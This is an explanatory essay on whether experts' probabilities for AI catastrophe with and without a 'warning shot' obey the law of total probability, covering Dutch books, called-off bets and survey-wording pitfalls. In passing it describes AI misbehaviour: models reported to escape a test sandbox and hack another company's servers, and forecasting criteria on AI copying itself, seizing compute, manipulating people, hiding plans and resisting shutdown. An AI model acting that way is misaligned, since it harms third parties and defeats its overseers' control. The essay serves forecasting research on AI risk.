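# Checking whether AI catastrophe estimates agree with and without a warning shot

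## Warning shots, catastrophe and the four probabilities

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is a serious AI incident that precedes a catastrophe but falls short of one. The catastrophe is usually human extinction or something close to it. Researchers estimating the risk sometimes ask experts about both events, and an expert may then give four probabilities: that a catastrophe happens, that a warning shot happens, that a catastrophe happens if there is a warning shot, and that a catastrophe happens if there is none. Any three of these normally determine the fourth, so an expert who gives all four can contradict an earlier answer without noticing.

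In forecasting, elicitation means obtaining probabilities from people by a set procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has elicited probabilities about AI. Its researchers first had to decide what would count as a warning shot.

### What counts as a warning shot

*What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo posted in March 2020, gives an early definition of a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI. One reply objected that this was a high bar, and that COVID-19 would probably fail it as a warning about pandemics. The definition is also a problem for conditional forecasts, because it counts only events that change people's minds. The probability of catastrophe "after a warning shot" then means the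 probability of catastrophe after most of the relevant skeptics have been persuaded.

*Preparing for a warning shot* defines the term without that feature, as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Observers can still disagree about whether a given episode displays misalignment. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern as saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that what alarms one person looks to another like a small bug with an easy fix.

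In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into another company's servers. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the episode a warning shot, while other experts see it as the trial and error of security work and no cause for panic. The two sides could agree on every detail of what the models did and still disagree about whether it was a warning shot.

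Forecasting questions avoid this by naming observable events and a deadline. In *Conditional Trees*, a study of AI risk, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts which events would change their minds about extinction, then rewrote the answers as questions that a later observer could settle with a yes or no. Two of these questions give usable definitions of a warning shot.

One question concerns an AI system that seeks power. The answer is yes if, by 2050, developers try to permanently disable or destroy an AI system of their own, by choice or because a regulator compels them, after it has shown at least one behaviour from a list. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop, and it must have acted autonomously. The listed behaviours include acquiring a large amount of computing power, taking control of a bank account, manipulating people into acting on its behalf,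 interfering with weapons, copying itself, and hacking.

The other concerns people whom AI systems shut out of ordinary life. It has a deadline of 2030, and any one of five events in a single country is sufficient:

- AI systems keep at least 1% of the population from all or a good part of their money for a year or more, or keep domestic account holders from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long;
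- in a liberal democracy, AI systems keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election;
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents, through flight bans or revoked documents for example, for at least three months;
- AI systems restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months;
- AI systems legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or employment for at least a year.

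For scale, McCaslin and colleagues note that felony convictions disenfranchise about 2.5% of the US voting-age population, half the threshold in the second item.

These are very different events. A power-seeking system might alarm its developers without harming anyone. Mass exclusion from banking or voting would harm a great many people, but it could happen with every AI system working as its owners intended, in which case *Preparing for a warning shot* would not count it as a warning shot. An expert could reasonably give the two kinds of warning shot quite different probabilities, and could also think that only one of them would be much evidence about the risk of extinction.

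The final wording of a question can also omit part of the expert's original idea. The expert behind the exclusion question had imagined a warning shot followed by an inadequate response, but the final wording covers only the harm. Another interviewee imagined a disaster that leads the United States, China and others to coordinate closely on AI safety. The final wording of that question includes the coordination, in the form of an international body, but not the disaster. Both interviewees were describing a warning shot, but the first scenario is a reason to expect catastrophe and the second is a reason for hope.

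McCaslin and colleagues define the catastrophe as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 people at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. A disaster in which AI systems killed a million people would not meet this definition. The study includes such a disaster, combined with a weak global response, among the events that might change an expert's estimate. Other researchers define catastrophe differently, so two percentages for "AI catastrophe" may refer to different outcomes.

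### Why forecasters ask about warning shots

A forecast about 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful, but a question that closes in 2030 or 2050 will be answered while people can still act on it. Such a question is worth watching if its answer would change an expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues call this effect the value of information, which is how far the answer to a question would move a person's estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is. An event scores low if it would change the estimate greatly but will almost certainly never happen, or if it is likely but wouldn't change the estimate.

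People disagree about whether a warning shot should raise or lower the estimate. It is a reason to raise it because it is evidence that AI systems are more dangerous than many people had supposed, but it may also provoke a response that makes catastrophe less likely. *Preparing for a warning shot* treats both effects as important. It says that mandatory oversight, or even a pause in development, might become politically possible only after a concrete incident, though governments could also respond badly.

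Others doubt that the response to a warning shot would achieve much. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions for an effective warning shot, including that it comes early enough, that people trace it to AI, and that it turns them against further AI development, and then applies these conditions to particular disasters. If an AI-designed pathogen caused a pandemic, for example, investigators might never establish that AI had played a part, and governments might use more AI to defend against the next outbreak. The paper concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an appropriate response.

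*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar view using a mathematical model of a race between AI developers. In the model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. A warning shot that only convinces everyone that a disaster would be worse than they had thought therefore leaves the pressure to deploy first almost unchanged, and it speeds up the race if a developer holds certain beliefs about itself and its rival. The exception is a shot severe enough to bring in new rules, such as liability for damage, that change what each side stands to gain. How far this applies to real developers depends on whether their race is as close to winner-takes-all as the model assumes.

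None of these arguments yields a number. An expert asked for one has to weigh the bad news in a warning shot against the response it might prompt, and report the net result.

### The four quantities

Probability here means degree of belief. Nobody can rerun the century many times and count how often it ends in catastrophe, so an estimate of 19% is not a measured frequency. It expresses how strongly a particular person, with the information that person has now, expects the event. A common way to give the figure a meaning is through betting: someone at 19% would think 19 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event occurs. (Nobody would collect on a ticket for human extinction, so in this case the bet is only an aid to thought.)

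A conditional probability is a degree of belief under a supposition. The expert supposes that a warning shot occurs and judges, from today's standpoint, how likely a catastrophe would then be. With C for catastrophe, W for a warning shot and the sign ¬ for "not", the four quantities are:

- P(C), the unconditional estimate, which takes every possible course of events into account;
- P(W), the probability of a warning shot;
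- P(C|W), read "the probability of C given W", the estimate on the supposition that a warning shot occurs;
- P(C|¬W), the estimate on the supposition that none occurs.

In the last of these, "no warning shot" means that no event meets the stated definition by the stated date. If the deadline is 2030, a mass exclusion from banking in 2031 counts as ¬W, and so does a frightening incident in 2028 that falls just below the thresholds. An expert could easily misread ¬W as a century with no AI accidents, and would then be estimating a different probability.

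Conditional probabilities also do not require one event to cause the other. A storm is more likely when the barometer is falling, but the falling barometer does not cause the storm. Similarly, P(C|W) may exceed P(C|¬W) simply because dangerous AI systems tend to produce both warning shots and catastrophes. McCaslin and colleagues therefore did not restrict their interviewees to events that would cause extinction.

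### One hundred futures

An example with counts shows how the four probabilities are related. Suppose an expert imagines 100 futures and considers them equally likely. Forty have a warning shot, and 10 of those end in catastrophe. The other 60 have no warning shot, and 9 of those end in catastrophe.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| No warning shot | 9 | 51 | 60 |
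| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

A warning shot occurs in 40 of the 100 futures, so P(W) is 40%. Of those 40, 10 end in catastrophe, so P(C|W) is 25%. Of the 60 futures without a warning shot, 9 end in catastrophe, so P(C|¬W) is 15%. In total, 19 of the 100 futures end in catastrophe, so P(C) is 19%. This expert thinks catastrophe is more likely if a warning shot occurs, even after accounting for any response to it.

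The 19 catastrophes are the 10 that follow a warning shot plus the 9 that do not. Every future falls into one group or the other, and no future falls into both, so the sum leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice. In probabilities, the first group contributes 40% of 25%, which is 10%, and the second contributes 60% of 15%, which is 9%. The general rule is the law of total probability:

P(C) = P(W)P(C|W) + P(¬W)P(C|¬W)

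The unconditional estimate is the average of the two conditional estimates, each weighted by the probability of its condition. An unweighted average of 25% and 15% would be 20%, which is too high because the condition with the 25% estimate is the less likely one.

The same rule holds for any number of groups if they cover every possibility and do not overlap. McCaslin and colleagues applied it to sixteen scenarios, one for each combination of yes and no answers to four questions. They had each forecaster assign the scenarios probabilities that summed to 100%, then showed the forecaster the overall probability of extinction those answers implied.

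Two other quantities sound much like P(C|W), and the table separates them. P(C and W) is the probability that both events happen. Ten futures in 100 contain both, so it is 10%. The numerator is the same as for P(C|W), but the count is out of all 100 futures instead of the 40 with a warning shot. Dividing by P(W) turns one into the other:

P(C|W) = P(C and W) / P(W) = 10% / 40% = 25%

The division requires P(W) to be greater than zero. A respondent should answer 10% when asked "What is the chance of a warning shot and then a catastrophe?" and 25% when asked "What is the chance of a catastrophe if there is a warning shot?"

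P(W|C) is the probability that a warning shot came first, given that a catastrophe occurs. Of the 19 futures that end in catastrophe, 10 contain a warning shot, so P(W|C) is about 53%. The gap between P(W|C) and P(C|W) can be much wider. If all 19 catastrophes had followed one of the 40 warning shots, P(W|C) would be 100%, while P(C|W) would be 19 in 40, or 47.5%.

People arguing about warning shots often rely on one of these quantities without naming it. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that early work on AI safety tended to assume things would go from seemingly fine to lost with no meaningful warning. That assumption implies that P(W|C) is low, but it doesn't determine P(C|W). *Will there be warning shots?* is mainly about P(W), which it describes as hard to judge. The doubts about whether governments would respond well concern P(C|W). Someone could accept all three positions, or any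 one of them alone.

### Agreement and accuracy

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, so the first check on an expert's four answers is whether they agree with one another. Suppose the expert with the 100 futures gives a 40% chance of a warning shot, a 25% chance of catastrophe if there is one, a 15% chance of catastrophe if there isn't, and a 10% chance of catastrophe overall. The first three answers imply 10 catastrophes in the futures with a warning shot and 9 in the rest, which makes 19% overall rather than 10%. At least one of the four answers has to change, although the arithmetic does not show which.

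A second question is what an expected change of mind implies about the estimate an expert should hold today. For example, an expert might put the probability of catastrophe at 19% and expect to raise it to 25% after a warning shot. If the expert also thinks a warning shot is almost certain, why is the estimate not already close to 25%?

An expert can pass both tests and still be badly wrong. A second expert might also put the chance of a warning shot at 40%, but put the chance of catastrophe at 2.5% with a warning shot and 1.5% without one. By the law of total probability, P(C) should then be 1.9%. If the expert gives that figure, the four answers are coherent, as are the first expert's with a P(C) of 19%. The two experts' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe differ tenfold, and checking for coherence can't show which is closer to the truth.

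## What the law of total probability requires of the four answers

Suppose an expert puts the chance of a warning shot at 40%, the chance of catastrophe if there is one at 25%, and the chance of catastrophe if there isn't at 15%. By the law of total probability, these answers imply an overall chance of catastrophe of 19% (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.15), but the expert puts it at 12%.

The expert's overall estimate of 12% is lower than both conditional estimates, so no change to the probability of a warning shot would make the four answers consistent. The contradiction is therefore harder to resolve than a seven-point gap would suggest in a forecast about the rest of the century.

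### The value each answer would need

Since P(¬W) is 1 − P(W), the law of total probability contains four separate quantities. Rearranging it gives a formula for each in terms of the other three, and the expert's own figures then give four implied estimates:

- P(C) = P(W)P(C|W) + P(¬W)P(C|¬W) = 10% + 9% = 19%, where the expert said 12%;
- P(C|W) = [P(C) − P(¬W)P(C|¬W)] / P(W) = (12% − 9%) / 40% = 7.5%, where the expert said 25%;
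- P(C|¬W) = [P(C) − P(W)P(C|W)] / P(¬W) = (12% − 10%) / 60% = 3.3%, where the expert said 15%;
- P(W) = [P(C) − P(C|¬W)] / [P(C|W) − P(C|¬W)] = (12% − 15%) / (25% − 15%) = −30%, where the expert said 40%.

Moving P(C), P(C|W) or P(C|¬W) to its implied value would make the answers coherent, but each change would imply a different set of opinions. With a P(C) of 19%, the expert would be more worried about catastrophe overall. With a P(C|W) of 7.5%, the expert would think catastrophe less likely with a warning shot than without one. With a P(C|¬W) of 3.3%, the expert would consider a future without a warning shot fairly safe. The expert could also change several answers by smaller amounts. Changing P(W) alone wouldn't work, because it would have to be negative.

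Some of these formulas magnify small errors. If the expert had said 13% overall instead of 12%, the implied P(C|¬W) would rise by 1.7 points, because the formula divides by 60%. For an expert who thought a warning shot 90% likely, it would rise by ten points. The same one-point change would move the first expert's implied P(W) by ten points, because that formula divides by the difference between the conditional estimates, which is only ten points. The implied P(C) is an average, so a one-point error in any of the other answers moves it by less than a point, making it the steadiest figure to compare with the expert's answer.

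### Why no value of P(W) can help

Replacing P(¬W) with 1 − P(W) and collecting terms puts the law in another form:

P(C) = P(C|¬W) + P(W)[P(C|W) − P(C|¬W)]

For this expert, P(C) is 15% plus P(W) times 10%. That would be close to 15% if a warning shot were almost impossible and close to 25% if one were almost certain. Every other value of P(W) gives something in between, so none gives 12%. Similarly, if the morning students at a school average 25 points on a test and the afternoon students average 15, the school can't average 12, however many students are in each group.

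P(C) must lie between P(C|W) and P(C|¬W). If those two are equal, P(C) must equal them, and P(W) can be anything. An expert who said 17% overall would satisfy this rule but still be incoherent, because the other three answers imply 19%. That expert could fix this by lowering P(W) from 40% to 20%. The expert who said 12% has to change an estimate of catastrophe, because no value of P(W) can produce 12%.

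Because the rule doesn't involve P(W), it also applies to someone who declines to put a number on the chance of a warning shot.

A different limit applies when P(C|¬W) is unknown. The catastrophes that follow a warning shot are only some of all the catastrophes, so P(W)P(C|W) can't exceed P(C). Dividing by P(W) gives:

P(C|W) ≤ P(C) / P(W)

With a P(C) of 12% and a P(W) of 40%, the expert's P(C|W) can be at most 30%. The relative risk, P(C|W) divided by P(C), is the factor by which a warning shot changes the estimate. It can't exceed 1 divided by P(W), so the more likely the expert thinks a warning shot is, the less it can raise the estimate. A warning shot with a 40% chance of happening can multiply the estimate by at most 2.5, and one with an 80% chance by at most 1.25.

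People with low estimates of catastrophe can easily break this limit. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a person whose P(C) is one in a million. That person can coherently assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that raises the estimate to 0.1%. A less extreme skeptic might put P(C) at 0.1%, think a warning shot is 10% likely, and say that one would raise the estimate to 5%. Catastrophes after a warning shot would then have a probability of 0.5%, five times the skeptic's figure for all catastrophes. With P(C) at 0.1% and P(W) at 10%, P(C|W) can be at most 1%.

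### Three answers or four

Researchers can save effort by asking for three of the probabilities and deriving the fourth. McCaslin and colleagues asked for P(C), P(W) and P(C|W) in their main survey. If the expert at 12% had answered only those three questions, the researchers would have derived a P(C|¬W) of 3.3% and seen nothing wrong.

With three answers, a contradiction appears only if the derived probability falls below 0 or above 1. For a derived P(C|¬W), this means that the answers are coherent whenever:

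P(W)P(C|W) ≤ P(C) ≤ P(W)P(C|W) + P(¬W)

For this expert, the lower and upper limits are 10% and 70%. Without the fourth answer, any overall estimate in that range would pass, but with it only 19% does.

The usual check, that P(W)P(C|W) is at most P(C), covers only the lower limit. McCaslin and colleagues built a version of it into their survey. The expert passes because P(W)P(C|W) is 10% and P(C) is 12%. Someone who gives a P(C) of 90%, a P(W) of 50% and a P(C|W) of 60% would also pass, since 30% is well below 90%. But those answers are inconsistent, because they imply a P(C|¬W) of 120%. In 100 futures, 50 would have a warning shot and 30 of those would end in catastrophe. Even if all of the other 50 ended in catastrophe, the total would be 80, which is less than the 90 this person's P(C) requires.

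A pessimist who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain unless a warning shot makes people take the risk seriously could easily give answers like these. A survey can detect the error by running the same check on survival, since P(W)P(¬C|W) must be at most P(¬C). Here the pessimist's answers imply a 20% chance of a warning shot followed by survival, but only a 10% chance of survival overall.

Two answers, P(C) and P(C|W), are usually too few to check for coherence, because a small enough P(W) makes any pair coherent unless P(C) is exactly 0 or 1. McCaslin and colleagues asked for only these two in the interviews that preceded their survey, and later wrote that they should have asked for the probability of the event too. The interviewers did ask for events that were at least 10% likely, so the relative risk for the first event an interviewee named can be at most ten.

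Deriving the fourth probability can also distort a survey's estimate of how informative a warning shot would be. McCaslin and colleagues define a question's value of information as the share of a person's uncertainty about catastrophe that the answer is expected to remove. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. With P(C) at 12% and the derived P(C|¬W) of 3.3%, learning whether a warning shot occurs would be expected to remove about 15% of the expert's uncertainty. If the expert instead keeps the 15% estimate for P(C|¬W) and corrects P(C) to 19%, the expected reduction is about 1.6%. A researcher who asked for only three probabilities would therefore rate the warning shot as roughly nine times more informative than a researcher who asked for all four and got that correction.

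The fourth question is worth asking for the few events that matter most to a study. With only three answers, an expert who has a definite opinion about a future without a warning shot can be wrong by a wide margin and never find out. The argument for asking only three questions is that each extra conditional question takes time, and the survey's superforecasters were already spending about 20 minutes on each event.

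### How much rounding and vagueness can excuse

Few people's estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are exact to the percentage point. An expert who says 40% may mean "a bit less than even" and be equally happy with 35% or 45%. A fair test therefore has to check whether any set of exact figures within the ranges the expert meant satisfies the law of total probability.

Rounding alone can explain only a small discrepancy here. If the expert rounded the three other answers to the nearest five percentage points, P(W) could be anywhere from 37.5% to 42.5%, P(C|W) from 22.5% to 27.5%, and P(C|¬W) from 12.5% to 17.5%. The implied P(C) then ranges from about 16% to 22%.

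Now let the expert give wide ranges instead: 30–50% for a warning shot, 20–30% for catastrophe if there is one, and 10–20% for catastrophe if there isn't. To find the lowest implied P(C), take the bottom of both conditional ranges, then the value of P(W) that gives more weight to the smaller of them. To find the highest, take the top of both and give more weight to the larger:

- lowest: 30% × 20% + 70% × 10% = 6% + 7% = 13%;
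- highest: 50% × 30% + 50% × 20% = 15% + 10% = 25%.

A stated 12% still fails the check, but now by only one percentage point. The expert could make the answers consistent by extending the range for a warning shot down to 20%, since 20% of 20% plus 80% of 10% is 12%. The expert could also treat the overall estimate as a range. If 12% means "somewhere from 10% to 15%", it overlaps with the implied range, so some sets of precise figures are coherent.

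That would be weak agreement, because an overall estimate of 13% requires all three of the expert's other answers to be at the bottom of their ranges. Best guesses near the middle of each range still imply a P(C) of about 19%, so the ranges show only that the expert's answers don't have to contradict each other. Recording and testing both the best guesses and the ranges is more informative.

### Called-off bets

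Counting futures shows why proportions must obey the law of total probability, but an expert's answers are degrees of belief. *Dutch Book Arguments*, by the philosopher Hájek, describes the most famous argument that degrees of belief should follow the same rules. The argument assumes that a person's probabilities match the prices at which that person would buy or sell bets. It then shows that if the probabilities break the rules, someone can combine bets at those prices into a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the person loses money whatever happens.

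A ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe is worth $12 to the expert who puts the probability at 12%. For a conditional estimate, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti supplied a different kind of bet, which the parties call off, with a refund, if the condition isn't met. *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) traces the idea to a typescript of September 1928. De Finetti's example was a bet that a coin, if thrown, will land heads. If nobody throws the coin, the person who bet on heads can't claim to have won.

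In classical logic, by contrast, "if someone throws the coin, it lands heads" counts as true when nobody throws it. On that reading, "if there is a warning shot, there is a catastrophe" would be true in 70 of the 100 futures: the 10 that have both, and all 60 that have no warning shot. The called-off bet leaves out those 60, so the catastrophe occurs in 10 of the remaining 40, which is the expert's 25%.

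The expert's conditional estimates therefore set the prices of two tickets:

- a $25 ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe follows a warning shot, nothing if there is a warning shot and no catastrophe, and a refund of $25 if there is no warning shot;
- a $15 ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe without a warning shot, nothing if there is neither, and a refund of $15 if there is a warning shot.

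A bookmaker sells the expert both of these and buys an ordinary catastrophe ticket from the expert for $12. If there is a warning shot, the expert gets the $15 back and loses $13, which is the $25 paid for the ticket still in force minus the $12 received. If there is no warning shot, the expert gets the $25 back and loses $3, which is the $15 paid for the other ticket minus the $12. A catastrophe changes neither result, because the expert would collect $100 on the ticket still in force and owe $100 on the ordinary one.

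The bets so far don't use the expert's P(W), and the expert still loses money, which fits the fact that no value of P(W) could make the answers coherent. One more bet makes the loss the same whether or not there is a warning shot. The bookmaker sells the expert a ticket that pays $10 if there is one, and an expert whose P(W) is 40% would pay $4 for it.

| | Conditional ticket still in force | Ordinary ticket sold | Warning-shot ticket | Total |
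|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | −$25 | +$12 | +$6 | −$7 |
| No warning shot | −$15 | +$12 | −$4 | −$7 |

On $100 tickets, the expert loses $7, which matches the seven-point gap between 12% and 19%. If the expert's P(C) were 19%, the ordinary ticket would sell for $19 and both rows would come to zero. If it were 22%, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of every bet and win $3, but in that case would need the bet on the warning shot.

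The argument also works for ranges if the expert buys only at the bottom of a range and sells only at the top. With the wide ranges, the expert would pay $20 and $10 for the conditional tickets and $3 for the warning-shot ticket, and would sell the ordinary ticket for $12. The expert then loses $1 whether or not a warning shot occurs, which matches the one-point gap between 12% and 13%.

The threat of a guaranteed loss is a reason to be coherent only if coherent people don't face it too. The mathematicians John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if a set of betting prices obeys the rules of probability, no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Hájek points out that people often leave out this half of the argument, and that the argument has a large gap without it.

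De Finetti also started from bets because he objected to the common definition of P(C|W) as P(C and W) divided by P(W). In 1931 he argued that it makes the rule connecting the three probabilities a disguised definition. As Baratgin recounts, de Finetti wanted a conditional probability to be a judgement in its own right, expressed in the price of a called-off bet. He later wrote down what a bettor would gain in each possible outcome from three bets, one on W, one on both C and W, and one on C given W. Unless P(C and W) equals P(W)P(C|W), an opponent can choose stakes that make the bettor lose in every outcome.

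Survey answers are more like de Finetti's judgements than the textbook ratio. They need checking because an expert who is asked to imagine a warning shot and judge what follows can break the law of total probability, which would be impossible if the expert worked out P(C|W) by division.

### Bets that nobody could collect

One objection is that a ticket on human extinction has a fair price of zero, however likely extinction is, because nobody could collect on it. If the expert values all the catastrophe tickets at zero, those prices are coherent, and a bookmaker can't make money from them. Taken literally, the betting argument then doesn't apply to the difference between 12% and 19%.

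People can still bet on extinction if the pessimist is paid first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI is likely to kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) reports a second bet, with Greg Colburn, on similar terms, with $250 paid in advance against $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date.

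The same device can fix the Dutch book. Each ticket now pays $100 if humanity survives, instead of if there is a catastrophe. The expert's prices become $88 for survival overall, $75 for survival if there is a warning shot and $85 for survival if there isn't. The bookmaker sells the expert the $88 ticket and buys the two conditional tickets from the expert. The expert again loses $13 if there is a warning shot and $3 if there isn't, and the $100 payments are due only if people are alive to make them.

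These prices still reflect more than probability. If a dollar today and a dollar in 2030 were worth the same, Caplan's terms would be exactly fair to someone who put the chance of the world ending at 50%. But the bet is also a loan, and doubling over about 13 years is a real interest rate of roughly 5.5% a year, which a borrower with no fear of AI might accept. In the bet with Colburn, the money doubles in under four years, a rate of about 19% a year or more. The value of the money also depends on how long the pessimist has to enjoy it, and a pessimist who saves it to cover the repayment gets little from the bet. So prepaid bets make it possible to wager on extinction, but they are a poor way to measure an expert's estimate to within seven points.

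A better reply is that the argument works even if nobody places the bets. An incoherent person may refuse to gamble, or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and so never lose any money. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in 1926, treated the laws of probability as laws of consistency. Later writers developed his remark into a different reading of the Dutch book, in which the loss only illustrates an existing fault: the person puts two values on the same thing, depending on how it is described. The expert values a single catastrophe ticket at $12, but values it at $19 in total when it is split into two tickets, one for catastrophes after a warning shot and one for the rest. The two tickets together pay $100 in exactly the same futures as the single one.

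A weakness of this reply is that it assumes the value of a collection of bets is the sum of the values of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus, and who might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. The article concludes that, under idealized assumptions about how beliefs guide choices, the Dutch book does reveal a defect in how a person evaluates options, but it does not conclude that merely having incoherent degrees of belief is always irrational.

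The narrower conclusion is enough for forecasts that inform policy, because people use them to evaluate options, and inconsistent answers are a problem there even if nobody bets on them. A government that used this expert's answers to set its budget for preventing catastrophe could justify spending for a 12% risk from one answer and for a 19% risk from the other three together.

Called-off bets have a difficulty that ordinary bets lack, because somebody has to find out whether the condition was met. Hájek gives the example of a person who thinks that, if the CIA is spying on them, they will probably never know. That person should still put a high value on a bet that they will know, given that the CIA is spying, because the bet takes effect only once they have found out about the spying.

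Warning shots can go unrecognized too. Suppose people recognize the warning shot in 30 of the 40 futures that have one, and respond well enough that only 3 of those 30 end in catastrophe. Of the 10 futures where nobody recognizes it, 7 end in catastrophe. P(C|W) is still 25%. But if the bookmaker refunds the stake whenever nobody has noticed a warning shot, the fair price of the $100 conditional ticket is only $10. The price matches the expert's conditional estimate only if a warning shot is defined as an event that a later observer could be expected to detect.

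## Contradictions that come from the questions

An expert who says 12% where the other three answers imply 19% may still have consistent beliefs. The law of total probability connects the four answers only if they are all about the same warning shot, catastrophe and dates. If the wording lets any of these change between questions, an expert with consistent beliefs can fail the check.

The expert with the 100 futures is coherent, so any contradiction in their answers must come from the questions. If the questions are well made, the expert answers 40% for P(W), 25% for P(C|W) (10 of 40 futures), 15% for P(C|¬W) (9 of 60) and 19% for P(C).

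### Futures that no question covers

Questions about warning shots often have several conditions, so it is easy to misread what counts as "no". McCaslin and colleagues asked about a disaster by 2050 in which AI systems kill more than a million people. For a yes, experts must also find that nobody in control of the systems intended the deaths, and that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%. The answer is therefore no if nothing happens, but also if more than a million people die and the response cuts that chance by at least 10%.

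Suppose the response is weak in 16 of the expert's 40 futures with a warning shot, and 8 of those 16 end in catastrophe. In the other 24 the response is effective, and only 2 end in catastrophe. A researcher asks about "a warning shot with a weak response" and then about "no warning shot". The expert gives the first case a probability of 16%, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% in the first case and 15% in the second. Neither question covers the 24 futures with an effective response. If the researcher applies the 15% to all 84 futures outside the weak-response group, the implied P(C) is 20.6% instead of 19%. The correct figure for those 84 futures is 11 in 84, or about 13%.

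A condition can also affect one answer and not another. Suppose the expert gives a 40% chance of any warning shot, but puts P(C|W) at 50% because they picture a weak response. The implied P(C) is then 29%. McCaslin and colleagues avoided this mismatch by settling the wording before asking for either probability.

A question's title can suggest a more serious event than its criteria require. The answer to their "deceptive behavior warning shot" question is yes if, for example, a leading lab's AI system does $10,000 of unintended damage while hiding its plan from people. For comparison, they put the average cost to a UK employer of a non-fatal workplace injury at about $14,000. An expert might use the $10,000 threshold to estimate P(W), then imagine something much more dramatic when estimating P(C|W).

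*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a similar problem between people. The study brought together 11 skeptics about AI risk and 11 people who were concerned about it. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned participant might picture an AI that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic might picture something that only technically meets the question's criteria. One person who switches between these two pictures is likely to contradict themselves.

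### Dates that do not match

The expert's 40 warning shots all come by 2050. Suppose 15 of them come by 2030, and 6 of those 15 futures end in catastrophe. If a survey asks for P(W) by 2030 but uses a 2050 deadline in the conditional questions, the expert answers 15% for P(W), 25% for catastrophe given a warning shot and 15% for catastrophe without one. These answers imply a P(C) of 16.5%. If all three questions use the 2030 deadline, the answers are 15%, 40% and about 15.3%, which imply the correct 19%.

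Deadlines can change while researchers are still writing the questions. McCaslin and colleagues list under 2040 an idea from an interview about companies whose AI repeatedly does damage on the scale of a major oil spill. In the final wording, the first incident can come as late as 2045 and the second up to five years after that, so a conditional estimate from the interview would not match a P(W) for the final question.

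The catastrophe needs a deadline too. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a group of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The skeptics' median probability was 7.6% before 2100 and 12% in the century after, while the concerned group's medians were 35% and 3%. A skeptic who forgot the 2100 deadline in one answer could more than double it, but a concerned participant's answer would hardly change. A survey that left out the date could make the skeptics look less coherent than the concerned group only because they put more of the risk after 2100.

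### When the catastrophe comes first

If a definition of a warning shot sets a minimum amount of harm but no maximum, the catastrophe itself can count as the warning shot. McCaslin and colleagues cite a question from a forecasting platform on whether, before 2032, an AI malfunction will kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. Human extinction would meet that description. One of their own questions requires a harmful AI event by 2040 and a second event at least two years later, by 2050. Extinction could be the second event.

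A warning shot has to come before the catastrophe, so a future in which the first serious incident is extinction belongs in the group without a warning shot. Suppose that 4 of the expert's 9 catastrophes in that group happen before the 2050 deadline. The expert might leave these 4 out of both conditional estimates, because extinction is too severe to be a warning shot but also hard to think of as a case of nothing happening. An expert told to imagine reaching 2050 without a warning shot would also leave them out, because reaching 2050 implies that people are still alive then. P(C|¬W) then falls to 5 in 56, or about 9%, and the implied P(C) falls to about 15%.

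The expert could also count the same four futures twice. If the expert counts them as warning shots when estimating P(C|W), that estimate rises to 14 in 44, or about 32%. With P(W) still at 40% and P(C|¬W) still at 15%, the implied P(C) is almost 22%.

### Two meanings of catastrophe

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stays below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. They also asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimates were 20% for existential catastrophe and 32% for mass deaths in the concerned group, and 0.12% and 1% among the skeptics.

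Suppose a participant gives both of the concerned group's medians, taking "catastrophe" to mean existential catastrophe in the unconditional question and mass deaths in the conditional ones. The stated P(C) will be 20% and the implied P(C) 32%. The participant's beliefs may still be coherent, because the two figures are probabilities of different events. For a participant with both of the skeptics' medians, the implied estimate would be about eight times the stated one.

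A precise definition helps only if people take in all of it. One skeptic in the study first focused on the words "million years". This participant later realized that a disaster before 2100 could also count if it led to extinction in 2120 or 2220, and partly for that reason raised an estimate of 0.1%. The participant then lowered the estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%, partly after working out that such a small world economy would mean at least 85% of the population had died. A concerned participant lowered an estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans survive. Many people would call that a catastrophe, but it doesn't necessarily meet the study's definition.

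### What "no warning shot" leaves open

A future without a warning shot may be one in which nobody builds powerful AI, or one in which powerful AI arrives but causes no incident before any catastrophe.

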